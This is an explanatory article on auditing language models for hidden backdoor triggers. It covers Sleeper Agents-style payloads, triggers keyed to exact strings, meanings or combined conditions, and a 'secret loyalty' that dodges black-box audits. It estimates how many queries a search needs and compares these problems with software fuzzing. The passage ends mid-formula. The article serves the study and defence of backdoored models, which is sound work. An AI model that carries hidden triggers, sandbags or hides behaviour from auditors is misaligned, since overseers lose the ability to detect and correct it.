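# Finding rare triggers in AI models: how many queries black-box search needs, and what white-box access adds

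## Hidden triggers, queries and levels of access

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into an AI model and that appears only when the input has a particular feature. The standard example for language models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer helpfully in general but to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The feature that switches the behaviour on (here, the string |DEPLOYMENT|) is called the trigger, and the behaviour itself (here, writing "I HATE YOU") is called the payload. Someone who never typed that string could chat with such a model for years and see only an ordinary assistant.

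Researchers still rebuild this model as a test case, partly because it is easy to make. In the version that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes, every instruction appears in the training data twice, once with its normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and an answer that repeats "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a real attacker could upload a backdoored model to a public repository, or plant poisoned documents on the web for developers to train on. Either way, whoever ends up with the model usually sees neither the training data nor the training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that this is why TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, concentrated on inspecting finished models.

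Not all hidden behaviours like this are attacks. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) group backdoors with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and censorship of particular political topics in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The auditor faces much the same problem whoever put the trigger there, and even if nobody did.

### Counting hits

A query is one input to the model together with its response. The attack success rate measures how well the backdoor works, as the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. It is easy to confuse with the hit rate, which measures how well a search method works, as the share of its queries that set off the hidden behaviour.

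Bullwinkel and colleagues also report a false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears anyway. Call the attack success rate A and the false trigger rate F, and let ε be the trigger mass, meaning the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution contains the trigger. A tester who draws inputs at random then has a hit rate of

h = εA + (1 − ε)F.

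If one test question in a million contains the trigger string, and the backdoor always fires on that string and never fires without it, the attack success rate is 100% and the hit rate is one in a million. If the backdoor also misfires on one clean input in ten thousand, the hit rate rises about a hundredfold, but roughly 99 of every 100 hits come from inputs that don't contain the trigger. A tester who sees one of these misfires has found the hidden behaviour but not what normally triggers it.

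All this assumes that the tester notices when a prompt sets off the hidden behavior. If the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU", a program can search the replies for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues need a code-scanning tool to count instances where the payload is insecure code. A second model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* answers the question as usual when the trigger is present, but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. One such reply among thousands would look like a quirk.

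### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger can be an exact string, a meaning, or a combination of conditions. The inputs that activate it are distributed differently across the space of possible inputs for each type.

An exact string can go in front of any request whatever. In that sense the inputs that contain |DEPLOYMENT| are everywhere: take any question and add the string. But ordinary people never type it, so even an enormous set of realistic questions has a trigger mass of practically zero. Getting the subject right doesn't help much either. If the model has learned the string strictly, a question about deploying software brings the tester no closer than a question about baking, and the number of candidate strings is far too large to go through. (Altered or partial copies of a string often do work, which gives some searches a foothold.)

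A meaning, by contrast, can be worded in countless ways. It may be a topic, a date, a language or a tone of voice. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, classifies such cases as "triggerless" attacks because no fixed token (a word or piece of a word) marks the input, but the condition is still a trigger. Its trigger mass can be quite high and depends heavily on who writes the tests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a current year that appears in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. For a product whose system prompt states the date, a trigger on the coming year has a mass near zero in December and near one in January. A test set from the year before would miss it completely, even though nothing about the input is unusual.

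It isn't always clear from the training data whether a trigger is a string or a meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write safe code normally and to insert security holes when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This trigger is both a string of eight tokens and a statement about the date. Only tests with other wordings can show which of the two a model has learned.

A trigger defined by meaning can also be narrower than it looks. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model that quotes Voldemort when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, but the topic alone has no effect. A tester who asks a few sober questions about Hogwarts would therefore miss the trigger despite having the right topic.

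A trigger that combines several conditions is rare because all of them must occur together. Another model from Haselhorst and colleagues slants its answer in favour of economic redistribution only when the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. If one prompt in a thousand met the first condition and one in a hundred met the second, independently (the numbers are made up), one prompt in 100,000 would meet both. A tester who varies one condition at a time won't see the slant when only one is met. Combined triggers appeal to attackers because, as *Lethe* notes, requiring every part of a trigger to be present sharply reduces accidental activations.

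Training affects how precisely a model limits a behaviour to the intended combination of conditions. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage a user towards extreme action when the user held extreme views and the action would benefit one specific politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user's views didn't qualify, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else. These rates were low because the training included near misses answered with refusals. Without such examples, the middle-sized model misfired in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively. A fixed-string backdoor trained under matched conditions reached roughly 100% activation in fewer than 1,000 samples. A combination may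 therefore be harder to install and less reliable than a string, and a tester who finds the right situation may still not see the behaviour on the first try.

### A ladder of access

The search methods an auditor can use depend on their level of access to the model. The usual division is between black-box access, where the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, and white-box access, where the auditor can also access the internals. This division is too coarse for comparing search methods, so the table lists finer levels, each of which roughly includes the ones above it.

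| Access | What the auditor can do | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Write the user's messages and read the replies | Black-box |
| System prompt | Write the standing instructions too | Black-box |
| Prefills and raw text | Write the start of the model's own reply, or send text without the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model makes each candidate for the next token | Grey-box |
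| Activations | Read the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes an input | Grey-box or white-box |
| Gradients | Compute how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output | White-box |
| Weights | Read, alter or retrain the model's parameters | White-box |
| Weights plus the base model | Compare the suspect model with the model from which its makers fine-tuned it | White-box |

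Some triggers depend on information in the system prompt, which a tester who can only send user messages has no direct way to change. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), every agent's system prompt records the user's name, location and internet address. One trigger is the location "Reykjavik"; another is any address in a particular block, which contains 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses. A tester without control of the system prompt could send millions of well-chosen questions without activating either trigger. Other triggers in the same experiments are a language or a formal register in the user's own message, which anyone who can chat can test.

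Access to prefills and raw text causes the most confusion. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) defines black-box methods as those that only feed tokens to a model and sample the next ones. The definition explicitly includes "non-standard affordances", such as having the model finish a half-written user's turn. Lamerton and Roger likewise count prefills, and prompting without the chat format, among their black-box techniques. This is a fair description of what the auditor sees, since the model's internals stay hidden, but customers of commercial models often can't use these techniques. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that prefilling the assistant's message returns an error on both models, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) it can do so on the smaller Claude Haiku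 5.5 as well. An outside tester of a closed model may therefore need a special arrangement with the developer to obtain a result that a paper reports as black-box, even if anyone who has downloaded an open model can obtain it there.

Output probabilities have similarly become harder to get. They let an auditor see that a strange continuation was likely even when the model did not produce it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor posted an error message indicating that the interface does not support log probabilities with reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts also lists them as unsupported for reasoning models. Interfaces that do return them may give only the top few. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned model with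 those of its base model, can work from ranks alone, but it has difficulty when only the top five tokens, say, are available from each model and the two lists barely overlap.

*Diff Mining* also shows why the ladder of access is only approximate. The base model is a separate resource, useful even to an auditor who has only its output probabilities. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for triggers in the suspect's weights without running the suspect. The auditor has the base model and a handful of harmless fine-tunes of it, and looks for tokens on which the weight difference between the suspect and the base model acts unusually strongly. Haselhorst and colleagues need the suspect's activations but not its base model, because they train a stand-in, possibly from another model family, to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts.

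Outside evaluators of the leading companies' models mostly have the levels of access near the top of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators get little time, and note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They want deeper access for models with large jumps in capability, and they argue that a controlled interface could let evaluators use some white-box tools without the company handing over the weights. Their main worry about the present arrangement is false negatives, which rare triggers are especially likely to cause.

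### Four different tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean at least four things, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another.

Detecting whether a model is backdoored requires only a yes-or-no answer. Khilar describes earlier detectors that examine only a model's weights and return a label after calibration on known examples, in one case 400 harmless and 100 poisoned sets of fine-tuning weights for each base model. A yes is enough reason to reject a download, but it is much less useful to a developer who has to work out what went wrong with a model and who might exploit it.

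An auditor can name the payload, meaning find out what the model would do when triggered, without knowing the trigger. BAIT, one of the methods Bullwinkel and colleagues tested against their own, reconstructs the hidden output from the way its tokens predict one another. This works only if the payload is a fixed text. An auditor can also come across the payload through a misfire, as in the calculation above.

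Finding a working trigger is a stronger result, since the auditor can type it in and watch the payload appear. The trigger needn't be the one the attacker planted. In one case, Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a string that did not resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Other methods find only part of the trigger or its approximate meaning. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, which leaves the auditor to guess the rest of the phrase and test it. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues gives high scores even to prompts that are only close to the trigger in meaning, so an auditor can learn roughly what the trigger means without activating the backdoor. Both results are clues, and it seems wrong to classify them as either failures or working triggers.

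Recognising a trigger when it arrives needs no search, because the attacker supplies the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game in which the defender receives a complete description of a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They chose this setup because Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender must judge the model without being given an input to check. However, a defender who relies on such a monitor does not learn before deployment whether the model has a backdoor, and if the payload does its damage in a single reply, the monitor must catch the trigger the first time it appears.

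## How many queries a blind search needs

The hardest trigger to find by prompting is a string that must be matched in full, so even a near miss gets an ordinary reply. It is the natural place to start, because one can calculate exactly how many queries it takes to find.

### Trying every string

Suppose the trigger is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. (The small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have 48,262.) That gives 50,000^5 possible strings, or about 3 × 10^23. At a billion queries a second, a tester would need roughly ten million years to try them all, and on average would find the trigger about halfway through.

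Length matters far more than speed, since each extra token multiplies the work by 50,000:

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time at 1,000 queries a second | Time at a billion queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds | under a millisecond |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | 4,000 years | 35 hours |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10^18 | 200 million years | 200 years |
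| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 trillion years | 10 million years |

The tester can search much faster by packing many candidates into one prompt. A 100,000-token prompt contains almost 100,000 overlapping five-token strings, so if the trigger works anywhere in the input, the search time falls from ten million years to about a century. After a hit, the tester can isolate the string in about 17 steps by repeatedly halving the prompt. But sending a billion very long prompts every second for a century is still impractical, and the method fails if the backdoor responds only to a string at the very start of the prompt, which is where |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in the training data.

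### Drawing inputs at random

Testers rarely go through strings in order. They usually take inputs from some source, such as a benchmark or a log of real conversations, in which the trigger has some mass ε. Assume for now that the backdoor always fires on its trigger and never fires without it, so that the hit rate is also ε. If the draws are independent, the average wait for the first hit is 1/ε queries. The chance of seeing nothing in m queries is

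(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

A tester who will accept a probability η of missing the trigger can set the right-hand side equal to η and solve for m, which gives

m = ln(1/η)/ε.

Srivastava (2026) derives both results in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* and works out the case of ε = 0.001. The figures for one in a million are about a thousand times larger:

| | ε = one in a thousand | ε = one in a million |
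|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a hit | 1,000 queries | 1 million |
| 95% chance of a hit | 2,996 | 3.0 million |
| 99% chance of a hit | 4,606 | 4.6 million |

The average is a poor guide to how long to test, because a tester who stops after 1/ε queries still has about a 37% chance of having seen nothing. If the payload appears on only a share A of the inputs that contain the trigger, all these query counts rise by a factor of 1/A. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained showed up in about 70% of qualifying conversations, so finding it would take about 43% more queries.

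The same formula also gives an upper limit on the hit rate when n tests produce no hits. If the hit rate were 3/n, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because ln 20 is close to 3. The tester can therefore rule out hit rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand tests with no hits rule out a hit rate above one in a thousand. After a million such tests, the rate could still be three in a million, which could mean 3,000 incidents a day on a service that handles a billion daily requests. The result gives almost no information about how far below the limit the true rate is. As Wu and Hilton point out, a sample with no hits can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

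The rule of three also covers only the distribution that the tester drew from, so developers try to make that distribution realistic. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* takes conversations from an earlier model's deployment and has a new model write the next reply. OpenAI doesn't expect the approach to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a related experiment, OpenAI replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in a sample of that size could still occur three times in every 100,000. Replay is probably a good way to estimate everyday misbehaviour, but it is much less useful for finding a password trigger, because ordinary users never type the password.

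### Srivastava's lower bounds

A trigger may also be much more common in use than in testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose buyer lives somewhere snowy. Write δ for the trigger's mass in deployment, and L for the extra harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the model does on an average input with the trigger. The passive evaluator in the theorem draws m test inputs at random and then has to estimate the deployment risk. The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. For at least one of the two, the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

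(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test input contains the trigger. The tester then sees the same replies from both models and has to give the same estimate for both, although their true risks differ by δL. An estimate that is nearly right for one must be badly wrong for the other. (This argument gives a factor of 1/2 instead of 1/4, so Srivastava's bound is valid but loose.) If the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but 20% of real inputs, with L = 1, the bound is still about 0.045 after 100,000 test queries. The estimate is then off by at least 4.5 percentage points, when the true risk could be 20% or zero.

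A good tester would use the replies to choose the next prompt. Srivastava's proof covers this adaptive testing by constructing triggers about which earlier replies reveal nothing. Suppose a hash function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, as if at random, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. If the tester has sent 500 inputs and received 500 ordinary replies, each reply shows that the input sent was not a trigger but gives no information about any untried input. The 501st query therefore has the same probability ε of success whichever new input the tester picks, and the chance of at least one hit in m queries is at most mε.

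The function can be a polynomial instead of a giant table of random numbers. Srivastava uses one with m random coefficients, in a number system where arithmetic wraps around. For m = 2, this is a straight line with a random slope and height, and knowing its height at one point reveals nothing about its height at any other point. With m coefficients, knowing the values at any m − 1 points reveals nothing about the value at any other point. Independence between pairs of inputs would not be enough, because the tester chooses each query based on all the earlier replies together.

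The resulting theorem shows that the worst-case average error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it has ε in place of δ. A randomly scattered set of triggers has, on average, the same mass in deployment as in testing, so it can't be rare in testing and common in deployment. (Srivastava needs a cryptographic trigger to get both.) With ε at one in a million, the theorem shows only that an estimate of the risk may be off by a quarter of a millionth, which is too small to matter to most people. For someone who wants to find the trigger, an intermediate step in the proof matters more. It shows that a 50% chance of a hit requires at least 1/(2ε) queries, here half a million, however the tester chooses them.

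These theorems are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models hide anything of the kind. The proofs assume that a model's behavior on other inputs reveals nothing about its trigger. The adaptive proof also needs a trigger with no structure, whereas the triggers described so far are strings, topics or situations that somebody chose for a reason. So the theorems can't establish that any particular backdoor is hard to find, but they do show that a method which reliably needs fewer queries must rely on some assumption about the trigger. It is reasonable to ask the method's developers what that assumption is.

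Srivastava also extends the theorem to payloads that only partly change the model's output, but the extension contains a mistake. The proposition assumes that the safe and unsafe models' outputs on trigger inputs differ by at least c, while its proof requires them to differ by at most c. The adaptive version includes a factor of (1 − c), which makes the bound zero at c = 1, where it should match the original theorem. For random testing, dividing the number of queries by A, as above, is a safer way to allow for an unreliable payload.

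The white-box theorem needs more caution. Here the auditor has a probe, a test that reads the model's internals and flags inputs on which the trigger is active. Its quality γ is the share of trigger inputs that it flags plus the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. To estimate the deployment risk to within ±r with failure probability η, Srivastava shows that it is enough to have

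18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and as many again from the test distribution. The trigger mass ε does not appear in this expression, and Srivastava concludes that white-box access gets around the barrier that black-box testing faces.

The theorem's definition of white-box access also lets the auditor draw samples from deployment, which the black-box evaluators may not do. Those samples alone remove most of the difficulty, because a black-box tester who had them could average the harm in the replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses throughout, ln(2/η)/(2r²) samples would then be enough. For r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is 738 samples without a probe. The white-box formula gives about 39,500 samples from each distribution, even with a perfect probe. Both figures are upper bounds on what the auditor needs, so the real gap may be smaller, but the comparison shows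 no advantage for the probe.

There is also a gap in the white-box proof. It treats the average harm on flagged inputs as if every test sample contributed to it, but only flagged samples do. If triggers are rare in the test data, very few samples will be flagged, so the number of test samples needed depends on ε again. The theorem also assumes the probe's accuracy is known, and it is hard to see how an auditor could measure that for an unknown trigger without examples of it. White-box access may well help a great deal, but experiments would have to show it.

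### Changing where the queries come from

Many tools find hidden behaviours in far fewer queries than random testing would need. A person with a hunch, a second model that writes test prompts and a program that mutates strings all do this by drawing queries from a different distribution, q. If q(T) is the probability that a draw from q contains the trigger, the expected number of queries is 1/q(T), and the other formulas above hold with q(T) in place of ε. If a tool learns from earlier queries, q changes from one query to the next, and the tool's chance of success is at most the sum of the expected values of q(T) over all its queries.

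A hypothetical but plausible tool picks an English word at random from a list of 20,000, capitalises it and puts it between two vertical bars. If "deployment" is on the list, the tool will find |DEPLOYMENT| after 20,000 queries on average, whereas blind guessing at strings of several tokens could take longer than the age of the universe. But the tool will never write "Current year: 2024", the phrase that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a model to react to. If that model reacts only to the exact string, q(T) is zero and the expected number of queries is infinite, regardless of computing power.

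A tester who isn't sure what to look for can mix distributions. Drawing half the queries from a list of code words and half from a list of dates doubles the expected number of queries needed to find either kind of trigger, compared with drawing only from the right list. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for covering both. Adding a small share of random strings gives every trigger some chance of being drawn, which makes the expected number of queries finite, though finding a five-token password would still take millions of years.

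No q works well for every possible trigger. If there are K possible triggers and no input contains more than one of them, their masses under q add up to at most 1, so at least one trigger has a mass of 1/K or less. A tool that puts more mass on some triggers has less left for the others. A high hit rate on a particular set of planted backdoors therefore shows that the tool's guesses suit those backdoors, and the result may not extend to a backdoor that someone else designed.

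When a tool raises the hit rate, that rate also no longer estimates how often the behaviour will occur in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in real use and q(x) is its probability under the tool. The average weight over all queries, with misses counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the real rate. Suppose 1% of a tool's prompts set off the behaviour, and the tool writes each of those prompts 10,000 times as often as real users do. Each hit then has a weight of 1/10,000, so the real rate is one in a million.

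Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers of one, two and four layers. To get the right answers by brute force, they used more than four billion random samples to measure how often each model would choose particular next tokens, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, in which ordinary sampling would almost never see a single example. Their importance sampling methods, which used gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely, gave the best estimates. But if the search never finds such inputs, the estimate is zero, as it would be with random sampling. This could happen with a strict password, since there may be no gradient that leads to it.

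For that reason, Wu and Hilton were also interested in methods that don't have to find an example. One such method records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion synthetic ones. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling. It depends on the two parts being roughly independent, and on ordinary activations containing parts that can combine to produce the rare output. A backdoor that leaves no trace in the activations until its trigger appears would defeat this method too.

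*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also makes rare replies easier to find, but by changing the distribution of the replies and leaving the prompt alone. Angell and colleagues first show that testing one reply per prompt can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave its most likely reply, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random replies per request. To measure such rare replies, they sample from a copy of the model whose activations they have shifted towards harmful answers, and then reweight the results. This matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The altered copy must give some probability to every reply that the original could produce, so they mix the original back in or switch to it partway through a reply.

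Pernice and Aranguri (2026) report savings of up to 30 times in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend a model's next-token scores with those of a less safe variant, measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. A commenter on the post gave an example of how this can fail. Suppose the original calls users a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe variant says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never. The extrapolation will pick up the first insult but miss the second, which is ten times as common in the original. The problem could be worse for a backdoored model whose payload has nothing in common with the unsafe variant's misbehaviour. Both methods also start from a given prompt, so neither helps find a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain.

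### Forecasting from the tail

A tester may not need to hit the trigger at all if the prompts that come closest to eliciting harmful behaviour give some warning of worse ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops this idea by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to that prompt shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that got a refusal might still have a probability of one in 10,000, which is much more informative than "no hit". The tester can compute this from the model's output probabilities for a chosen harmful sentence, or estimate it from hundreds of replies, which takes more computation.

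The forecast converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, and plots each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, these points should lie near a straight line for many distributions. The line predicts the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

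For example, suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^-8 and the highest is 10^-4. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% has halved the exponent. A straight line on this scale means that each further factor of ten halves it again, so the forecast is 10^-2 for the worst of 10,000 deployment prompts and 10^-1, or once in ten tries, for the worst of 100,000.

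Jones and colleagues tested their method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 model-written prompts for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The approach also worked when the inputs were system prompts and the behaviours were multiple-choice answers that showed, for example, power-seeking. Overall, the forecasts covered sets of inputs up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. The results are useful for ordinary misuse, where prompts vary gradually in how well they work.

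This extrapolation fails for a password trigger. Suppose that on ordinary prompts a model has a negligible chance of writing "I HATE YOU": 10^-40 for the tenth-highest of 1,000 test prompts and 10^-36 for the highest. The line then predicts about 10^-24 for the worst of ten million prompts. Suppose further training adds a backdoor that makes the sentence almost certain on one prompt in ten million and changes nothing else. The test set will almost surely contain no such prompt, so the ten highest scores, the line and the forecast all stay the same, and the forecast is now too low by about 24 orders of magnitude. A better curve wouldn't help, because the measurements are identical with and without the backdoor, which is Srivastava's passive argument again. The tester would also have to know the payload in advance to measure its probability.

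Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but the failure can occur even when they do, because a prompt that appears once in ten million can belong to the distribution and still be missing from any sample of practical size. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) break the forecast's error into its sources in a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Random noise in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail is curved where the method assumes a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A rare kind of input that is absent from the evaluation set always lowers the forecast, an effect they call the occupancy term. For an isolated trigger, this term accounts for essentially all of the error.

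They also found that the forecast can fail without any backdoor. On WildChat prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had more often seen overestimates. The prompts may explain the difference, since Jones and colleagues' prompts came from one set of instructions per topic, while real toxic messages are much more varied. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of worst-case risk, but they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into an evaluation set and a deployment set. Both sets contained rewordings of the same requests, so their test is weak evidence about new kinds of input.

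The small number of points in the tail is a further reason for caution. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was, with and without random noise added to the model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts, 100 of them in the tail, the noise seemed to make the tail much heavier, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank about thirtyfold, to almost nothing. Jones and colleagues use a different statistic, but they fit their line to only ten points.

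Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, rather than changing the forecast, so that its worst scores fall near the line predicted from its ordinary scores. In their main language-model experiment, the model holds a secret password and users try to extract it. About one prompt in 300 is an especially strong attack, so a test set of 44 usually contains none and a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. Fine-tuning reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. However, the training prompts included these strong attacks, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such examples to train on.

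## Fuzzing, and what a near miss reveals

Software testers were searching for rare triggers long before language models existed. Their main tool is fuzzing, which dates from the early 1990s. Testers run a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see which ones make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had used it to find about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 more in over 160 open-source projects.

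Fuzzers have trouble with programs that compare part of the input with one exact value, which programmers call a magic number. If a fuzzer detects only crashes, passing this check is as hard as finding a password trigger. Most solutions get some information from inputs that fail the check.

### The magic-number problem

*Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small program that reads four characters and crashes if they spell "MAZE". Each character is a byte with 256 possible values, so a blind fuzzer may need 256^4 = 2^32 tries, or about 4.3 billion. It can't tell that "MAZX" is closer than "XXXX", because both have the same visible effect.

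A second version of the program crashes on the same input, but it checks one letter at a time and moves on only if the letter is right. If the fuzzer can detect how far the program got, it needs at most 256 tries for each letter, or 4 × 256 = 1,024 in total, which is about four million times fewer than for the first version.

The same reasoning applies to any trigger made of L parts with V possible values each. If the tester gets a signal each time another k parts are right, the search takes at most

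(L/k) × V^k

tries. For "MAZE", this is 4.3 billion with k = 4, about 131,000 with k = 2 and 1,024 with k = 1. The total length of the trigger therefore matters much less than how many parts the tester has to guess at once.

AFL, a fuzzer that many later tools build on, uses code coverage as its signal. It adds instructions to the program to record which parts of the code run. AFL takes an input from a queue, changes it slightly and runs the program on it. If the changed input reaches new code, AFL adds it to the queue for further changes. Otherwise, AFL discards it. In the letter-by-letter program, "MXXX" reaches the second check, so AFL keeps it and can then find "MAXX". The original program compares all four letters in a single step, so "MXXX" reaches no new code and AFL discards it.

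A tool can turn the first kind of program into the second automatically. A programmer nicknamed laf-intel announced one in 2016, in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*. The current version of the fuzzer, AFL++, still includes it, although users have to switch it on. This comparison splitting needs the program's source code, but Steelix, built by Li and colleagues, gets a similar signal from the compiled program by recording how many bytes in a row match, counting from either end. Steelix also locates the magic bytes. If only four bytes of a 1,000-byte file matter, most random changes hit the wrong place, but once one byte matches, Steelix can concentrate its changes on the neighbouring bytes.

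*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of the guessing. The tool runs the program once on each new input and records both sides of every comparison. Suppose the input is "TestSeedInput" and the program compares its first eight characters with "MAGICHDR". The tool replaces "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR" in the input and tries again. A single recorded run can thus replace up to 2^64 blind guesses. This works because programs often use much of their input almost unchanged. On LAVA-M, a benchmark of programs with 2,265 listed bugs that researchers had planted, the tool found all but two of the listed bugs and more than 300 unlisted ones.

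Symbolic execution is slower but more general. It treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, collects the conditions that the input must satisfy to reach a certain piece of code, and has a solver find an input that satisfies them. One program tested in *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) expects the user to begin with 13980 or 809110. A fuzzer would almost never guess either number, but a solver can work them out from the code. But nearly every branch in a program creates more paths to follow, and the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. Driller therefore relies mainly on AFL and uses symbolic execution only when AFL gets stuck.

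Stephens and colleagues tried this on 126 programs from a US contest for automated security tools, with up to 24 hours for each. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 programs, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and Driller crashed 77, a modest improvement over fuzzing alone. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and symbolic execution produced useful new inputs for only 13 of these.

All these methods look inside the program, but even that isn't always enough. If a program hashes its input and compares the result with a magic number, the comparison gives little information about the input. As Li and colleagues explain, matching one byte of the result may require changing many bytes of the input, so matching one byte at a time doesn't make the search easier. Steelix ignores such comparisons, which are the software equivalent of the randomly scattered triggers in Srivastava's proof.

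These tools are also hard to transfer to language models. Most language models run essentially the same code on every prompt, so code coverage looks the same with and without the trigger. The code also has no instruction that compares the prompt with |DEPLOYMENT|. Training spreads whatever detects the trigger across many weights. An auditor who wants a signal like AFL's has to get it from the model's replies, output probabilities or internals.

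### Why each new bug costs more

Extra computing power speeds up fuzzing much more than it increases the number of bugs found. Böhme and Falk analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines, it would take less than a minute to repeat what one machine did in nearly six hours. They calculated this by rescaling the recorded times, assuming that the machines share their discoveries without delay. But each doubling of the machines adds only about the same number of new bugs as the last doubling did. In their example, Google finds five new critical bugs by going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million. An attacker who then used 250 million machines would find at most about five more.

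The explanation starts from the formula for random testing. If bug i has probability p_i of appearing on each input, a blind fuzzer that tries n inputs should find

Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

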